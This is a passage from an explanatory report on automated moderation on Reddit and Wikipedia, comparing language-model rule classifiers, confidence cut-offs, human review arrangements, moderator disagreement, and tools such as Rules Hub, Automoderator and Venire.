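| Evidence required | 46 | 47% | 54% | 55% |
| User or post labels ("flair") | 140 | 46% | 47% | 53% |
| Reposts | 83 | 44% | 43% | 45% |
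| Low effort | 21 | 43% | 38% | 38% |
| Rules about a location | 25 | 30% | 38% | 40% |
| Rules that fit no group | 713 | 59% | 51% | 61% |

Kachwala and colleagues suggest that models score well on civility and self-promotion rules because so many communities have them. Across all rule types, however, the link between how common a rule is and models' accuracy was weak, and statistically significant for only one model. Hate speech rules are also fairly common, yet GPT-5.2 scored 53% on them, perhaps because it often chose a related rule about civility.

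Some rules are hard to apply because the comment doesn't contain the necessary information. For example, a model can't recognise a repost without knowing what others have posted. The smallest groups don't support firm conclusions, because with 21 pairs the margin of error is about 15 points either way.

Of the rule types in the table, precedents helped most with rules that fit no group, raising accuracy by 9 points. Many of these are presumably local rules that a model would not have encountered elsewhere. The ungrouped rules were also among the most common in the training data, so Jev was more likely to find a relevant case.

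### Can confidence scores decide which cases people see?

Jev returns a confidence score with each choice. A moderation team could let the software handle cases above a certain score and send the rest to a person. Mazzoni and Failla tried a cut-off of 0.8 with rules and precedents.

| Test | Accuracy on all cases | Share above the cut-off | Accuracy above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six large subreddits | 65.1% | 45.0% | 79.5% |
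| Wider test set | 53.6% | 41.0% | 67.6% |

The scores are somewhat informative, since on the wider set they imply accuracy of about 44% below the cut-off, compared with 68% above it. But of 1,000 comments, the software would decide 410 by itself and get about 133 of those wrong. Some of these errors would be violations flagged under the wrong rule, which matter less if the software only has to decide whether to remove the comment.

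In the large subreddits, a score of 0.8 from Jev meant close to an 80% chance of being right, but on the wider set Jev was overconfident, so a small community could not rely on a cut-off that worked in a large one. Jev's scores are good enough to help sort a queue, but not to remove comments without review. Laya's scores were much less useful. Only 4% of its decisions on the wider set passed the cut-off, and 56% of those were correct.

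Jev's confidence scores worked much better on the simpler task of labelling posts as safe or unsafe on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. With precedents, 72% of its decisions passed the confidence cut-off, and 94% of those were correct. Confidence scores may therefore be more useful for widely recognised harms than for local rules.

### Why ModQ scores so much higher

ModQ and GPT-5.2 both read a comment and a list of rules, but the tests that gave them 0.86 and 58% differ in almost everything else, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

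| | ModQ on Reddit | ModQ on Lemmy | GPT-5.2 on PluRule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on moderators' decisions from this dataset | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average number of rules to choose from | 3 | 6 | 7 to 8 |
| Source of the acceptable comments | Same post | Random, same community | Same post, closest conversation |
| Age of the rules | Up to 2021 | In force at the time | November 2025 |
| What counts as correct | Right category, or no rule broken | Right category, or no rule broken | The exact rule, or no rule broken |

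Jev's results give a rough idea of how much each difference matters. In the six large subreddits, its exact accuracy with rules alone was 53%. Counting any flag on a violation as correct, even if it names the wrong rule, raises this to 64%, and adding precedents raises it to 71%. ModQ-Select's macro-F1 for the same basic decision was 0.86 on Reddit. Accuracy and macro-F1 are close enough on fairly balanced data for a loose comparison, though the communities are different. On that comparison, the scoring method accounts for about a third of the gap between 53% and 0.86, and a handful of precedents for about a fifth.

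Training probably accounts for much of the rest. ModQ was trained on tens of thousands of decisions, and in the main test its training data usually included comments from the community being tested. NormVio's classifier had the same advantage and did nearly as well without being given any rules. The fine-tuned models of 2024 and 2025 also beat GPT-4o at predicting their own communities' removals. ModQ scored lower in communities that were not in its training data, as one would expect if much of its success came from training on the same communities.

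The data may also have made the task easier. On Reddit, Samory and colleagues couldn't retrieve every subreddit's full rules, so they built each list from the rules that moderators had cited in NormVio. This left out uncited rules, which made the choice easier. On Lemmy, the acceptable comments were a random sample, so a comment's topic alone could sometimes suggest that it was a violation.

Training ModQ on PluRule would show how much of the difference is due to the data. PluRule includes 9,155 training pairs, but nobody appears to have published such a test. The results for subreddits with no training pairs would be the most useful, because a new community has none either.

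Such a community could also borrow precedents instead of a whole model. For example, a new gaming forum might give the model its own rules together with decisions from an established forum that it considers well run. Its moderators could first read those decisions and delete any they disagreed with, which they cannot do with a trained classifier. Mazzoni and Failla used precedents only from the same subreddit, so their 12-point gain doesn't show whether borrowed precedents would help.

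## 2019–2026: What human reviewers add, and what review costs

Shared models still make too many mistakes to moderate alone, so their developers usually expect a person to check the results. How many mistakes that person can correct depends on how a team divides the work between people and software. Reviewers also make mistakes, disagree with each other and have little time.

### Four ways to divide the work

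A model can rank the comments already in the moderation queue, add flagged comments to it, remove comments that a moderator checks later, or remove comments without any check.

| The model | Acceptable comment with a high score | Violation with a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the queue | Stays up, but a moderator reads it sooner than necessary | Waits at the bottom of the queue, and only if a user or filter put it there |
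| Flags for review | Stays up, but takes a moderator's time | Stays up until a user reports it |
| Removes, with later review | Disappears until a moderator restores it | Stays up until a user reports it |
| Removes alone | Disappears until its author notices and complains | Stays up until a user reports it |

In the earlier example, the model wrongly flagged 1,900 of 10,000 comments. Moderators would have to approve those harmless comments under the second arrangement, while the model would delete them all under the fourth. None of the arrangements helps with violations that the model scores low, which someone else has to notice.

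AutoModerator can already work under the third arrangement, by holding a comment back until a moderator approves it. If a team stops clearing its queue, those comments stay hidden, as they would under the fourth arrangement.

### How moderators work through the queue

In the 2025 survey by Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, over 84% of moderators said they at least sometimes leave the queue to find more information about an item. They read the surrounding conversation, look up the user's history or check how the team handled similar cases. One moderator of a book forum searches the web to find out whether a cover is real. Most of the classifiers described so far receive none of this information, and access to it is probably the reviewers' main advantage.

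Some reviews are less thorough. Another moderator clears a queue of up to 150 items in under ten minutes, or about four seconds each. That leaves little time to consider anything beyond the comment's text, which the classifier has already processed.

How much a ranking would help depends on the order in which moderators review items. Of the 106 who used the queue, 56 went straight through it at least some of the time, so a ranking would change what they read first. Others chose their own order. Some started with the oldest items because that seemed fairer, and some put users' reports ahead of AutoModerator's. If a team clears the whole queue every day, a ranking affects only the timing of each decision.

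Ranking could also increase duplicate work, because moderators who all start at the top of the same list will presumably handle the same items more often. Almost three quarters of respondents had handled the same item as a colleague. This was usually rare, but some large teams found it a frequent waste of time, and a few moderators start from the middle or far end of the queue to avoid it.

### How often moderators disagree

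In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of moderation logs from 24 subreddits that had chosen to publish them. Many of these subreddits are political or controversial. The logs contain 4.27 million approvals and removals from before December 2022. The researchers call a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, took opposite actions on it.

The paper reports that about one in seven cases was disputed, but this seems to be a share of actions. Disputed cases accounted for 578,251 actions, with at least two actions per case, so there were at most about 289,000 disputed cases among 3.7 million comments, or 8%. The paper also attributes 46% of disputed cases to bots, yet reports that in 87% of them a bot acted first and a person last. Both figures make sense if bots took 46% of the actions in disputed cases, because when a bot removes a comment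 and a person then approves it, each has taken one action.

Most disputes were therefore between a person and a bot. In one, AutoModerator removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren". Alipour and colleagues call such cases overmoderation by bots. Some overmoderation may be deliberate, since a team can set AutoModerator to hold back anything suspicious and expect to approve much of it.

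Only about 8% of disputes began and ended with a human decision. Moderators rarely re-examine each other's decisions, so this low figure doesn't mean that they nearly always agree. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two experiments in which moderators judged old comments from large discussion subreddits. Pairs of moderators disagreed on 13% of the comments in one experiment (the paper also gives 16%) and 23% in the other. Their judgements differed from the original decisions 26% and 28% of the time.

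In the logs, trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading, in which users of one subreddit descend on another, were also more common among disputed cases. Rules on formatting, links and spam caused few disputes. These comparisons cover only the minority of comments for which the logs contain a usable reason. Moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had, on average, served 51 days longer than that colleague. Because people often moderate for years, this small difference only weakly supports the researchers' view that experts correct beginners.

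Alipour and colleagues then tested six language models on 24,000 cases, half approvals and half removals. Each case included a comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, reached a macro-F1 of 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and 0.59 on disputes that involved a bot. On disputes between people it scored 0.51, about the same as random guessing.

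The researchers suspect that better models won't solve this. Their test can't show whether they are right, because the models were given neither the conversation nor the user's history, and they did poorly even on undisputed cases. Some disputes may be hard to resolve only when the reader has just the comment.

### The highest accuracy a model can reach

If moderators disagree, no model can match all their decisions. Suppose a share q of the team would decide a comment differently from the majority. The best a model can do is predict the majority's decision, and a randomly chosen moderator will contradict it with probability q. Two randomly chosen moderators disagree with probability

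d = 2q(1 − q)

The experiments measured the average of d. The model's lowest possible error rate is the average of q, which depends on how the disagreement is spread over the comments. If all comments are equally contentious, q = (1 − √(1 − 2d))/2, which is 7% when d is 13%. If the moderators instead split evenly on some comments and agree completely on the rest, the average of q equals the average of d, so it is also 13%.

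A perfect predictor of the majority would therefore agree with individual decisions between 87% and 93% of the time in the first experiment. In the second, where d was 23%, the range is 77% to 87%. The best fine-tuned model of 2024 averaged about 78% on balanced data, so it might have little room to improve in a community like the one in the second experiment. The limit on plain accuracy is probably higher for an ordinary day's comments, because no moderator would remove most of them.

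A model can exceed this limit if its input includes which moderator will decide, because it can learn that person's habits. The other way to raise measured accuracy is to compare the model's decisions with the majority vote of several moderators, but that requires several people to judge each case.

### Venire: a panel for contested cases

Koshy and colleagues built Venire to choose the cases that most need review by several moderators. It adds a voting option to Reddit's moderation queue. A case sent to a panel stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted, and the majority decides the outcome. Moderators can't see earlier votes before casting their own.

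To recommend cases, Venire uses a version of BERT to predict how each moderator on the team would decide on a comment. The model's input is the comment, preceded by a code for the moderator. If Venire predicts that 70% of the team would remove the comment, the chance that two randomly chosen predictions differ is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. The model can learn from ordinary moderation logs, in which most cases have only one decision.

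The researchers first simulated panels using 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. They took one rating at random as the initial decision. For cases sent to a panel, they drew a second rating, and a third if the first two differed, then compared the result with the majority of all five. The most effective method sent a case to a panel when the initial decision differed from the predicted majority. Using panels for just over 30% of cases, this method matched the actual majority about as often as using panels for every case.

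Choosing the cases with the highest predicted disagreement found more disagreements than choosing at random, but it barely improved consistency. When people are split three to two, another vote is almost as likely to come from the minority as from the majority.

A second simulation was closer to real moderation. Crowd workers applied r/changemyview's rule against rudeness to 3,280 comments. One person judged each training comment, and ten people judged each of the 200 test comments. About 60% of cases needed a panel. Since each panel takes one or two extra votes, moderators would have to make 60% to 120% more decisions, compared with 30% to 60% more in the first simulation.

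The model and the crowd workers each predicted correctly 62% of the time whether people would largely agree on a comment. The published precision and recall imply that people largely agreed on about 61% of the comments, so always predicting agreement would have done almost as well. It therefore seems very hard to tell from a comment alone whether people will disagree about it.

In the final study, six moderators from other communities used Venire for about 20 minutes each as if they were new moderators of r/changemyview. Five said the predictions influenced whether they called a panel, usually because a prediction differed from their own judgment. Five also said Venire helped them as newcomers, and four said the predictions helped them understand the community's norms. In earlier interviews, moderators had expected it to be a safety net for new recruits but worried about extra work and delays.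 One said that after three days a decision about a post no longer matters. Another suggested using panels for appeals, so they wouldn't delay the first decision. Koshy and colleagues did not test Venire in a live community.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Venire is designed to find cases on which people would disagree, while Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, looked for cases that the model is likely to get wrong. In their set-up, people review a fixed share of comments and the model decides the rest.

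A common approach is to review the comments with the highest toxicity score, p. The researchers compared this with reviewing those with the highest uncertainty, p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is 0.5. A comment scored 0.95 has an uncertainty of about 0.05, while one scored 0.5 has an uncertainty of 0.25. The model is probably right about the first comment, so reviewing the second is more useful.

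They defined review efficiency as the share of reviewed comments on which the model would have been wrong. If reviewers never make mistakes, then

combined accuracy = model's accuracy + share reviewed × review efficiency

For example, if a model is right about 92% of comments, people review 10%, and the model would have been wrong about 40% of those, the combined accuracy is 96%.

The researchers trained several versions of BERT on Wikipedia discussions and tested them there and on comments from about 50 news sites. They report that having people review the comments the model was uncertain about raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. The combined AUC of people and model rose by only about 0.01, but on Wikipedia this was still a larger gain than from any change of model. As the share of comments people could review grew, choosing comments by toxicity score eventually found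 more errors per comment read than choosing by uncertainty, and on the news sites this happened at a smaller share. Choosing by uncertainty still gave a higher combined AUC.

No people took part in these tests, which assumed that reviewers are always right. That assumption is least plausible for borderline comments, where moderators are most likely to disagree. If two moderators would disagree about a comment, sending it to one of them replaces the model's guess with that person's opinion.

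The method also misses errors that the model makes confidently. A classifier that has learned to treat a reclaimed slur as abuse may score a friendly comment 0.98 and remove it without review. Kivlichan and colleagues warn about this, and found that a standard technique for reducing bias made their uncertainty estimates less reliable. Jev had the same problem in October 2026, when about a third of its most confident answers were wrong on the wider set of subreddits.

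A fixed rule for what to review also doesn't account for how busy the reviewers are. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) point out that each new case delays the others, and harmful posts stay up in the meantime. Their algorithm sends a post to review only if the expected benefit outweighs the added delay, so it becomes more selective as the queue grows. In simulations it did substantially better than methods that ignored the queue, but they too assume that reviewers always judge correctly.

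### Letting people decide where the model may act

Moderators can also decide in advance which comments a model may act on. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), people chose keywords for which they trusted the model. The software then acts only on comments that contain one of those keywords and that the model predicts are toxic. An AutoModerator keyword rule would catch every comment containing the keyword, including friendly ones.

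The researchers recruited 240 crowd workers. Some chose keywords for the model, with or without explanations of its predictions, while others wrote ordinary rules that reported every comment containing a given word. Each person submitted at least ten words and earned a bonus for correct reports, minus a penalty for wrong ones. The model was trained on Wikipedia comments. Half of the participants used it on Wikipedia, where its F1 was about 0.8, and half on Reddit, where it was about 0.6.

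On both sites, the model was significantly more precise when it acted only on comments containing people's keywords than when it acted on every comment. With this restriction, it also beat ordinary keyword rules on Wikipedia, partly because it could handle words such as "you", which appear in both insults and normal conversation, but it did no better than those rules on Reddit. A community that borrows a model is in the same position as the Reddit group, so on this evidence it might do just as well with AutoModerator.

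Explanations did not help people choose better keywords. A list of the words that the model relied on most helped them work faster, but on Reddit it reduced the precision of their keywords as a set. The list seems to have encouraged them to pick a common swear word that Reddit users often use in harmless comments.

The study measured precision but not recall, since the software ignores any comment without a keyword. Experienced moderators might also choose better words than crowd workers. Unlike a confidence threshold, a keyword list lets moderators leave out words the model is known to misread, such as a reclaimed slur.

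### Do reviewers defer to the model?

If reviewers accept whatever the software suggests, review adds little. On Wikipedia, a model called ORES scores edits for likely damage, and a page of recent changes highlights those above certain thresholds. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020) used these thresholds as a natural experiment to measure how much a flag changes what editors do. They compared edits just below and just above each threshold in 23 language editions. These edits have nearly the same score, so a jump in how often editors undo them should be due to the flag. The table shows the estimates for English Wikipedia.

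| Flag | Undone, just below the threshold | Undone, just above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 6% | 17% |
| Likely damaging | 25% | 47% |
| Very likely damaging | 73% | 80% |

The jumps don't prove that editors deferred to the model, because a flag also draws attention to edits that nobody would otherwise have checked. If editors had been accepting bad flags, other people would probably have restored more of the undone edits. Restorations of edits by users without an account instead fell slightly, from 3.1% to 2.8% of undone edits at the middle threshold and from 3.3% to 2.9% at the highest. This is mildly reassuring, but a third person has to notice a mistake before reversing it, and may trust the same flags.

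The flags also reduced editors' bias in favor of registered users. Just below the middle threshold, editors undid 33.5% of edits by users without an account and 15.5% of those by registered users. Just above it, they undid 50.2% and 44.5%. Without a flag, editors had apparently been giving registered users the benefit of the doubt. But the lowest flag widened the gap between registered users with and without a profile page.

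The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in another field in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Volunteer moderators with long queues also have reason to avoid extra effort. Deference to the AI may also help explain why Crossmod's four reviewers agreed with 95.3% of its flags.

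People doing their own jobs may be less easily swayed. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of over-reliance in nine studies and none in four. The four tested experts on realistic tasks, while most of the nine used crowd workers or unfamiliar tasks. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) reports that people labelling hate speech agreed with each other about as much with a model's hints as without them (kappa 0.59 and 0.57). Agreement should have risen more if the hints had pulled everyone towards the same answer, but the study did not check whether the labels moved closer to the model's.

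A model's advice can also change which biases reviewers show. In *Power Echoes* (2026), 50 people judged conflicts between a more powerful party and a less powerful one, some with AI suggestions and some without. The suggestions weakened most of the biases in favour of the more powerful party, but strengthened one and introduced another.

Having reviewers decide before they see the model's answer reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Two of Venire's six testers did this unprompted. Another said that if unsure, "I would probably just go with what the model predicts". A queue can easily hide the prediction by mixing the model's flags with users' reports without labeling them, but moderators then lose a clue about which items are urgent.

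### False alarms and volunteers' time

Too many false alarms can lead people to stop using the tool. When Lai and colleagues ran a version of their model on a subreddit to report toxic comments, the moderators asked them to shut it down because so many reports were wrong. On Wikipedia, editors left alone about 83% of the edits just above the lowest threshold.

A team can limit the work that false alarms cause by setting the model's threshold to match the time it has for review. At ten seconds per comment, moderators can review 180 comments in half an hour a day, so the team could set the threshold to produce about 180 flags a day. The model would then miss more violations, but moderators who switch it off because of too many false alarms lose all of its help. A fixed number of flags also makes models easy to compare, since the better model is the one whose 180 flags contain more violations.

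### Violations that nobody reviews

Retraining a model on moderators' decisions about its own flags can hide the violations it misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a community receives 80 plain insults and 20 coded ones a day. The model flags 76 of the plain insults and 2 of the coded ones, and reviewers confirm all 78. Plain insults then make up 97% of the confirmed violations available for retraining. If the team also treats unreviewed comments as acceptable, the 18 missed coded insults train the model to accept similar comments. Measured only on reviewed comments, the model's recall is 100%, but its true recall is 78%.

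Lykouris and Weng prevent this by sending some posts to reviewers, even ones that look harmless, so that the model can learn from the decisions. To protect reviewers' time, they allow only one such post in the queue at a time. They proved that under their assumptions the loss from learning this way shrinks over time, but they tested the method only in simulations.

A simpler method is a random audit, in which moderators read a random sample of the comments that the model left alone. Park and colleagues' workers did this and found that about 1% of such comments broke a norm. Reading 300 comments takes about 50 minutes at ten seconds each. If three of them are violations, the estimated rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 2.9%. In a community with 10,000 unflagged comments a month, that range corresponds to about 20 to 290 missed violations. An audit of this size would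 reveal a serious failure, but it couldn't show whether a new model is slightly better than the old one.

Users also report violations that the model missed, and collecting these reports takes moderators no extra work. But the reports depend on who reads a comment and who bothers to report it, so they can't replace a random sample.

### Appeals

Appeals can correct the opposite error, the removal of an acceptable comment. They matter most when the model removes comments without human review, because the comment's author may then be the only person who knows about the mistake. But authors won't appeal if they don't notice the removal or don't think a complaint is worth the trouble, so the share of appeals that succeed isn't the model's error rate. To estimate that rate, moderators would also have to review a random sample of removals.

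The European Union requires some human involvement at this stage. Under Article 20 of its Digital Services Act of 2022, online platforms must let users complain, free of charge and for at least six months, about decisions to remove their content or suspend their accounts. People can also complain if a platform leaves up something they reported. Suitably qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and platforms may not rely on software alone to make them. Article 20 doesn't require a person to check the original removal, so a platform can still let a model remove comments without human review.

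The rule covers platforms that serve users in the EU, wherever the company is based. It exempts firms with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, unless the EU has designated their service as a very large platform. The duty falls on the company that runs the platform, and the Act defines content moderation as something providers do, so it is less clear whether a volunteer's removal of content under a subreddit's own rules is covered. A Fediverse server run by a few volunteers would usually be small enough to be exempt, so its users would depend on whatever appeals process the administrators chose to offer.

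## 2023–2026: Shared models in use on Reddit and Wikipedia

Volunteers on Reddit and Wikipedia can now use shared models that their site's operator builds and runs. Reddit offers a harassment filter, which was trained on past decisions and applies the same general standard for harassment in every subreddit, and Rules Hub, which uses each subreddit's own rules. On Wikipedia, one model scores edits in dozens of languages, and the volunteers of each language edition decide how to use the scores.

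### Reddit's harassment filter

In 2024, Android Authority found text in Reddit's Android app stating that a large language model now detected harassment. Reddit's help page said the model was trained on "moderator actions and content removed by Reddit's internal tools and enforcement teams". The app text mentioned the enforcement teams' findings first and called moderators' actions "also an input".

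The filter is therefore at least partly a cross-community model. Neither description lists the communities whose moderators contributed or explains how much their decisions counted compared with those of Reddit's staff. Some training examples also came from Reddit's other automated tools, so the model may have learned those tools' mistakes.

Reddit has much better data for this than outside researchers do. It can see which comments moderators approved and whether a person or a bot made each removal. Both would help with the labelling problems in the 2016–17 dataset, though Reddit hasn't said whether it used either.

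Moderators can turn the filter on in their community's mod tools, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Now Use an AI Model To Fight Harassment*. They choose between a low setting, which catches less but makes fewer mistakes, and a high one. A label in the moderation queue marks what the filter catches as possible harassment. Moderators can also list words for the filter to ignore. A forum for gay users could list a reclaimed slur, for example, but some abuse containing that word might then get through.

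Harassment is a sensible choice for a shared model because most large subreddits seemed to remove personal attacks. But Kim and colleagues found that subreddits differ in which kinds of rudeness they tolerate. Two settings let a community be stricter or more lenient overall, but they don't let it accept blunt advice while removing mild insults.

Until September 2026, the filter could also act too late to protect the person being insulted, because Reddit could send a notification of the reply before the filter removed it. According to Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), Reddit began delaying reply notifications by a few seconds that month in communities that use its harassment or mature content filters, so that the filters can finish first.

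### Rules Hub

Reddit announced Rules Hub in August 2026, after several months of tests with moderators from more than 700 communities. It uses a language model to judge whether a post or comment breaks the intent of a rule written by the subreddit's moderators. Moderators choose which rules it enforces and whether it sends a suspected violation to the moderation queue, filters it (hides it until a moderator approves it) or removes it.

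ModQ and PluRule tested this rule-reading approach. Wikipedia's Automoderator tool instead combines a model trained on many communities' decisions with a threshold that each community sets.

| | Harassment filter | Rules Hub | Automoderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for its judgement | Decisions by moderators and Reddit's staff | The subreddit's written rules | Edits that volunteers undid on many Wikipedias |
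| What the community controls | Whether to use it, how strict it is, words to ignore | Which rules it enforces and what it does | Whether to use it and how certain it must be |
| What happens to a suspected violation | It waits in the queue | Queue, filter or removal | The software undoes the edit |

A model that is given a community's rules still interprets them based on the other text it was trained on, so it may count different posts as "excessive" self-promotion than the moderators would. If the moderators notice the difference, they can correct it by writing a more exact rule, which is easier than retraining a classifier.

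Rules Hub also cannot enforce every rule. One moderator said it could handle only two of their subreddit's eight, according to Scott in *Reddit mods*. The same moderator called AutoModerator "load bearing", and another told Reddit to stop fixing things that weren't broken. Reddit's vice-president of community conceded that the tool was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator, though Reddit still plans for it to do so for enforcement. These are a few reactions from one discussion, and moderators who were content with the tool had less reason to comment.

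Leaving out some rules may be a strength, because it avoids enforcing them badly. On PluRule, GPT-5.2 was much worse at applying some kinds of rule than others. Reddit announced in September that improvements to its model would allow it to enable some rules that had been turned off, so it evidently turns off rules that the model can't support. It has not published how accurate the model must be on a rule before it enables that rule.

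### Who has access, and what they can test

Newly created subreddits got Rules Hub first. Horne reports that in August, Reddit planned a wider release later in 2026 but thought the tool wasn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. Releasebot lists two more groups from September 9: communities with no AutoModerator configuration and moderators who had recently signed up for early access. October's list of changes doesn't mention the tool.

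This order makes sense because a new community has no working set-up to break and no past removals to train on. But a new subreddit also has hardly any older posts on which moderators can test a rule before switching it on.

Even for an established community, such a test measures false alarms more precisely than missed violations. Suppose its moderators try Rules Hub on 300 old posts, of which 15 broke a rule. If the model flags 14 of the 285 acceptable posts, the false positive rate is about 5%, with a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points. If it catches 12 of the 15 violations, its recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 96%. The sample also needs to include posts that moderators removed, because posts that are still up would contain few violations, and most of those would be ones the moderators missed or chose to allow.

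A test can also go out of date. When Reddit improves the model, decisions may change in every community that uses it, even where the rules stay the same. Reddit promised to contact communities before enabling rules that had been off, but in that announcement it made no similar promise about rules already in force. A cautious team would therefore repeat its test after each update.

Once the tool is running, moderators can read logs that explain its actions. Social Media Today points out that automation may cause more false positives as moderators become less involved in individual decisions, although Reddit says it will maintain a high level of human oversight. The logs help only if someone reads them, and a logged explanation may not reveal what actually caused the decision.

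A new team that isn't sure how the model will apply its rules can start by sending suspected violations to the queue. After a few weeks, the team can compare the model's flags with its own decisions and let the software filter posts under the rules where the flags were usually right.

### One model for many Wikipedias

Wikipedia's volunteers have used models to find vandalism for much longer. ORES, the system whose flags TeBlunthuis and colleagues studied, needed a separate model for each language edition. To build a model for damaging edits, volunteers usually had to label thousands of examples by hand. Volunteers on many smaller editions never did this, so those editions had no model.

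In *Fair Multilingual Vandalism Detection System for Wikipedia* (2023), Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues trained one model for 47 languages. They labelled each edit by whether another editor had reverted, or undone, it, which every language edition records through routine editing. A multilingual version of BERT scores the text that an edit adds, changes or removes. A second classifier combines these scores with other information about the edit to estimate the chance that someone will revert it.

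A revert has many of the same weaknesses as a removal on Reddit. It doesn't always mean vandalism, since editors also undo honest mistakes and changes they disagree with. But Wikipedia's language editions have more standards in common than subreddits do. Deleting half an article or inserting an insult is unwelcome in every edition, whereas subreddits differ on whether they allow jokes.

The new model was more accurate than ORES and less biased against editors without an account. Improving both at once is hard because the reverts used as training data may be biased. TeBlunthuis and colleagues' results suggest that editors are quicker to undo unflagged edits by people without an account. A model trained on such reverts can raise its measured accuracy by treating the lack of an account as a warning sign, because the reverts used to test it may have the same bias.

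Hiding the editor's status from the model would not fully solve this, because newcomers write differently from experienced editors, for instance by leaving out citations or formatting, and a model can learn to treat those habits as warning signs. Reddit has a similar problem with new users. Many subreddits hold back posts from accounts that are new or have little karma (points earned from other users' votes). Reddit wants communities to rely less on these limits, which keep out genuine newcomers, but Scott objects that they also stop people who open new accounts to evade bans.

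### Automoderator

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation that hosts Wikipedia, built Automoderator to undo edits that a shared model scores as very likely to be reverted. Each language edition decides whether to use the tool and what score an edit must reach to be undone. Turkish Wikipedia adopted it first, in 2024, and other editions have followed.

Letting each edition set its own threshold matters because the same score can mean different things in different languages, and because volunteers can then decide how many good edits they are prepared to lose. But the threshold changes only how strict the tool is, so adjusting it cannot fix a model whose scores don't match the edition's own view of which edits are bad.

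Automoderator does not revert edits by administrators or bots. This prevents some embarrassing mistakes, but the remaining mistakes affect less established editors, who are the least likely to know how to challenge them. Anyone can restore an edit that Automoderator has undone, and editors can report false positives.

ClueBot NG, an in-domain model that has undone vandalism on English Wikipedia since 2010, catches less vandalism when its threshold is more cautious. According to its Wikipedia page, it catches about 40% of vandalism when it may wrongly undo at most 0.1% of good edits, and about 55% when that limit is 0.25%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 edits, assuming that 5% are vandalism.

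| Highest false positive rate allowed | Vandalism undone | Good edits undone | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 of 500 | About 10 of 9,500 | 95% |
| 0.25% | 275 of 500 | About 24 of 9,500 | 92% |

The looser setting would catch 75 more acts of vandalism and undo about 14 more good edits. The bot uses the stricter setting. Its operators accept missing most vandalism because people also check recent changes. A small Wikipedia with few people checking might reasonably choose the looser setting.

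None of the Reddit models described earlier comes close to this precision at a realistic base rate. Much vandalism is easier to recognise than a breach of a local rule, so the comparison doesn't show that Wikipedia's software is better. But it indicates how rare false alarms must be before volunteers will let a tool act without human review.

### Which mistakes outsiders can count

Reddit does not appear to have published false positive rates, reversal rates or appeal results for either the harassment filter or Rules Hub. Reddit (2025) did tell investors that its newer moderation tools were live in over 3,000 communities, which had 30% more active moderators. Those tools predate the general release of Rules Hub, and communities that try new tools may have been growing anyway. The number of moderators also doesn't measure the software's accuracy.

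Reddit could calculate a reversal rate from its own records by counting how often moderators approve items that the filter held back. Outsiders can do this only for the few subreddits that publish their moderation logs. On Wikipedia, the public history of each page normally shows both Automoderator's reverts and any later decision to restore an edit, so anyone can count how often people overrule the software.

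A low reversal rate is still weak evidence of accuracy on either site, because people don't reverse mistakes they haven't noticed. In October 2026, Reddit began testing automatic notices to people whose posts a moderator had removed by hand without giving a reason. The test excludes comments and anything removed by AutoModerator, so it doesn't notify authors whose comments are removed by software, even if no person has looked at them.

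### Depending on a central model

Google is closing Perspective, the toxicity scorer it launched in 2017, at the end of 2026. Websites have used it to sort or hold back comments, and many of the studies described earlier used it for labels or for comparison.

A site that uses Perspective sends each comment to Google and gets back a score, so it has no copy of the model to keep. If the site switches to another service, its moderators have to choose a new threshold, because a score of 0.8 from one model may correspond to 0.5 from another. They could keep their workload steady by picking a threshold that flags the same number of last month's comments, but the new model would flag different comments. They would need to read some of these to find out whether the change had helped or harmed particular groups of users.

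Perspective's closure also affects researchers. Bin Zia and colleagues used it to decide which Fediverse posts were toxic, and after the closure nobody will be able to label new posts in exactly the same way.

Communities can avoid this by keeping their own copy of a model. Some models, such as ModPair's, are small enough for a volunteer to run on a cheap server. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes the code for its models, so others could keep running them if the foundation stopped. But a saved model slowly goes out of date as language and rules change, and most volunteer teams have nobody who could retrain it. For them, a central service that someone else maintains may be worth the risk of losing it.

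Reddit stopped accepting new requests for public access to its data interface on October 31, 2026, and will end the remaining public access in March 2027. Bots that use the interface have to move to Reddit's developer platform, and The Next Web reports that Reddit is spending $1 million to help developers move them. A community that wanted to run an independent tool like Crossmod would then depend on what that platform allows. The change may also affect the research behind such tools, because anyone who wants to repeat Chandrasekharan and Gilbert's data collection with current removals will probably need Reddit's permission.
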